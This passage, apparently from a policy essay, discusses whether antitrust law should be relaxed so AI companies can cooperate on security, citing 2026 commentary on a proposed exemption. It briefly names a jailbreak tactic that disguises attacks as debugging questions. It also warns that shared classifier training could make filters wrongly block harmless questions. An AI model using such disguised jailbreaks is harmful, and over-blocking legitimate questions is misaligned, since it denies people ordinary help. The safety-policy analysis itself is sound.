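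Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported the bill because they thought antitrust law could deter legitimate cooperation. Senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The administration then criticized the companies' request, as Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify standards that hurt competition.

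There is little evidence that antitrust law is blocking useful work. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, cites a 2025 joint evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released. Fear of antitrust law may explain that limit, but companies also have a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from a rival. Anthropic and its partners drafted their jailbreak scale without an antitrust exemption. Guidance would still be useful because, as the free-market group CEI notes, regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. Regulators have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

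Companies can also work together in ways that do less to make their filters alike. If a new jailbreak disguises attacks as debugging questions, they could share the technique and a set of test cases, while each sets its own threshold. They should use the shared cases only for testing and train their classifiers on their own examples. Otherwise they may all learn to block the same harmless questions, as Bommasani and colleagues' results on shared training data suggest.
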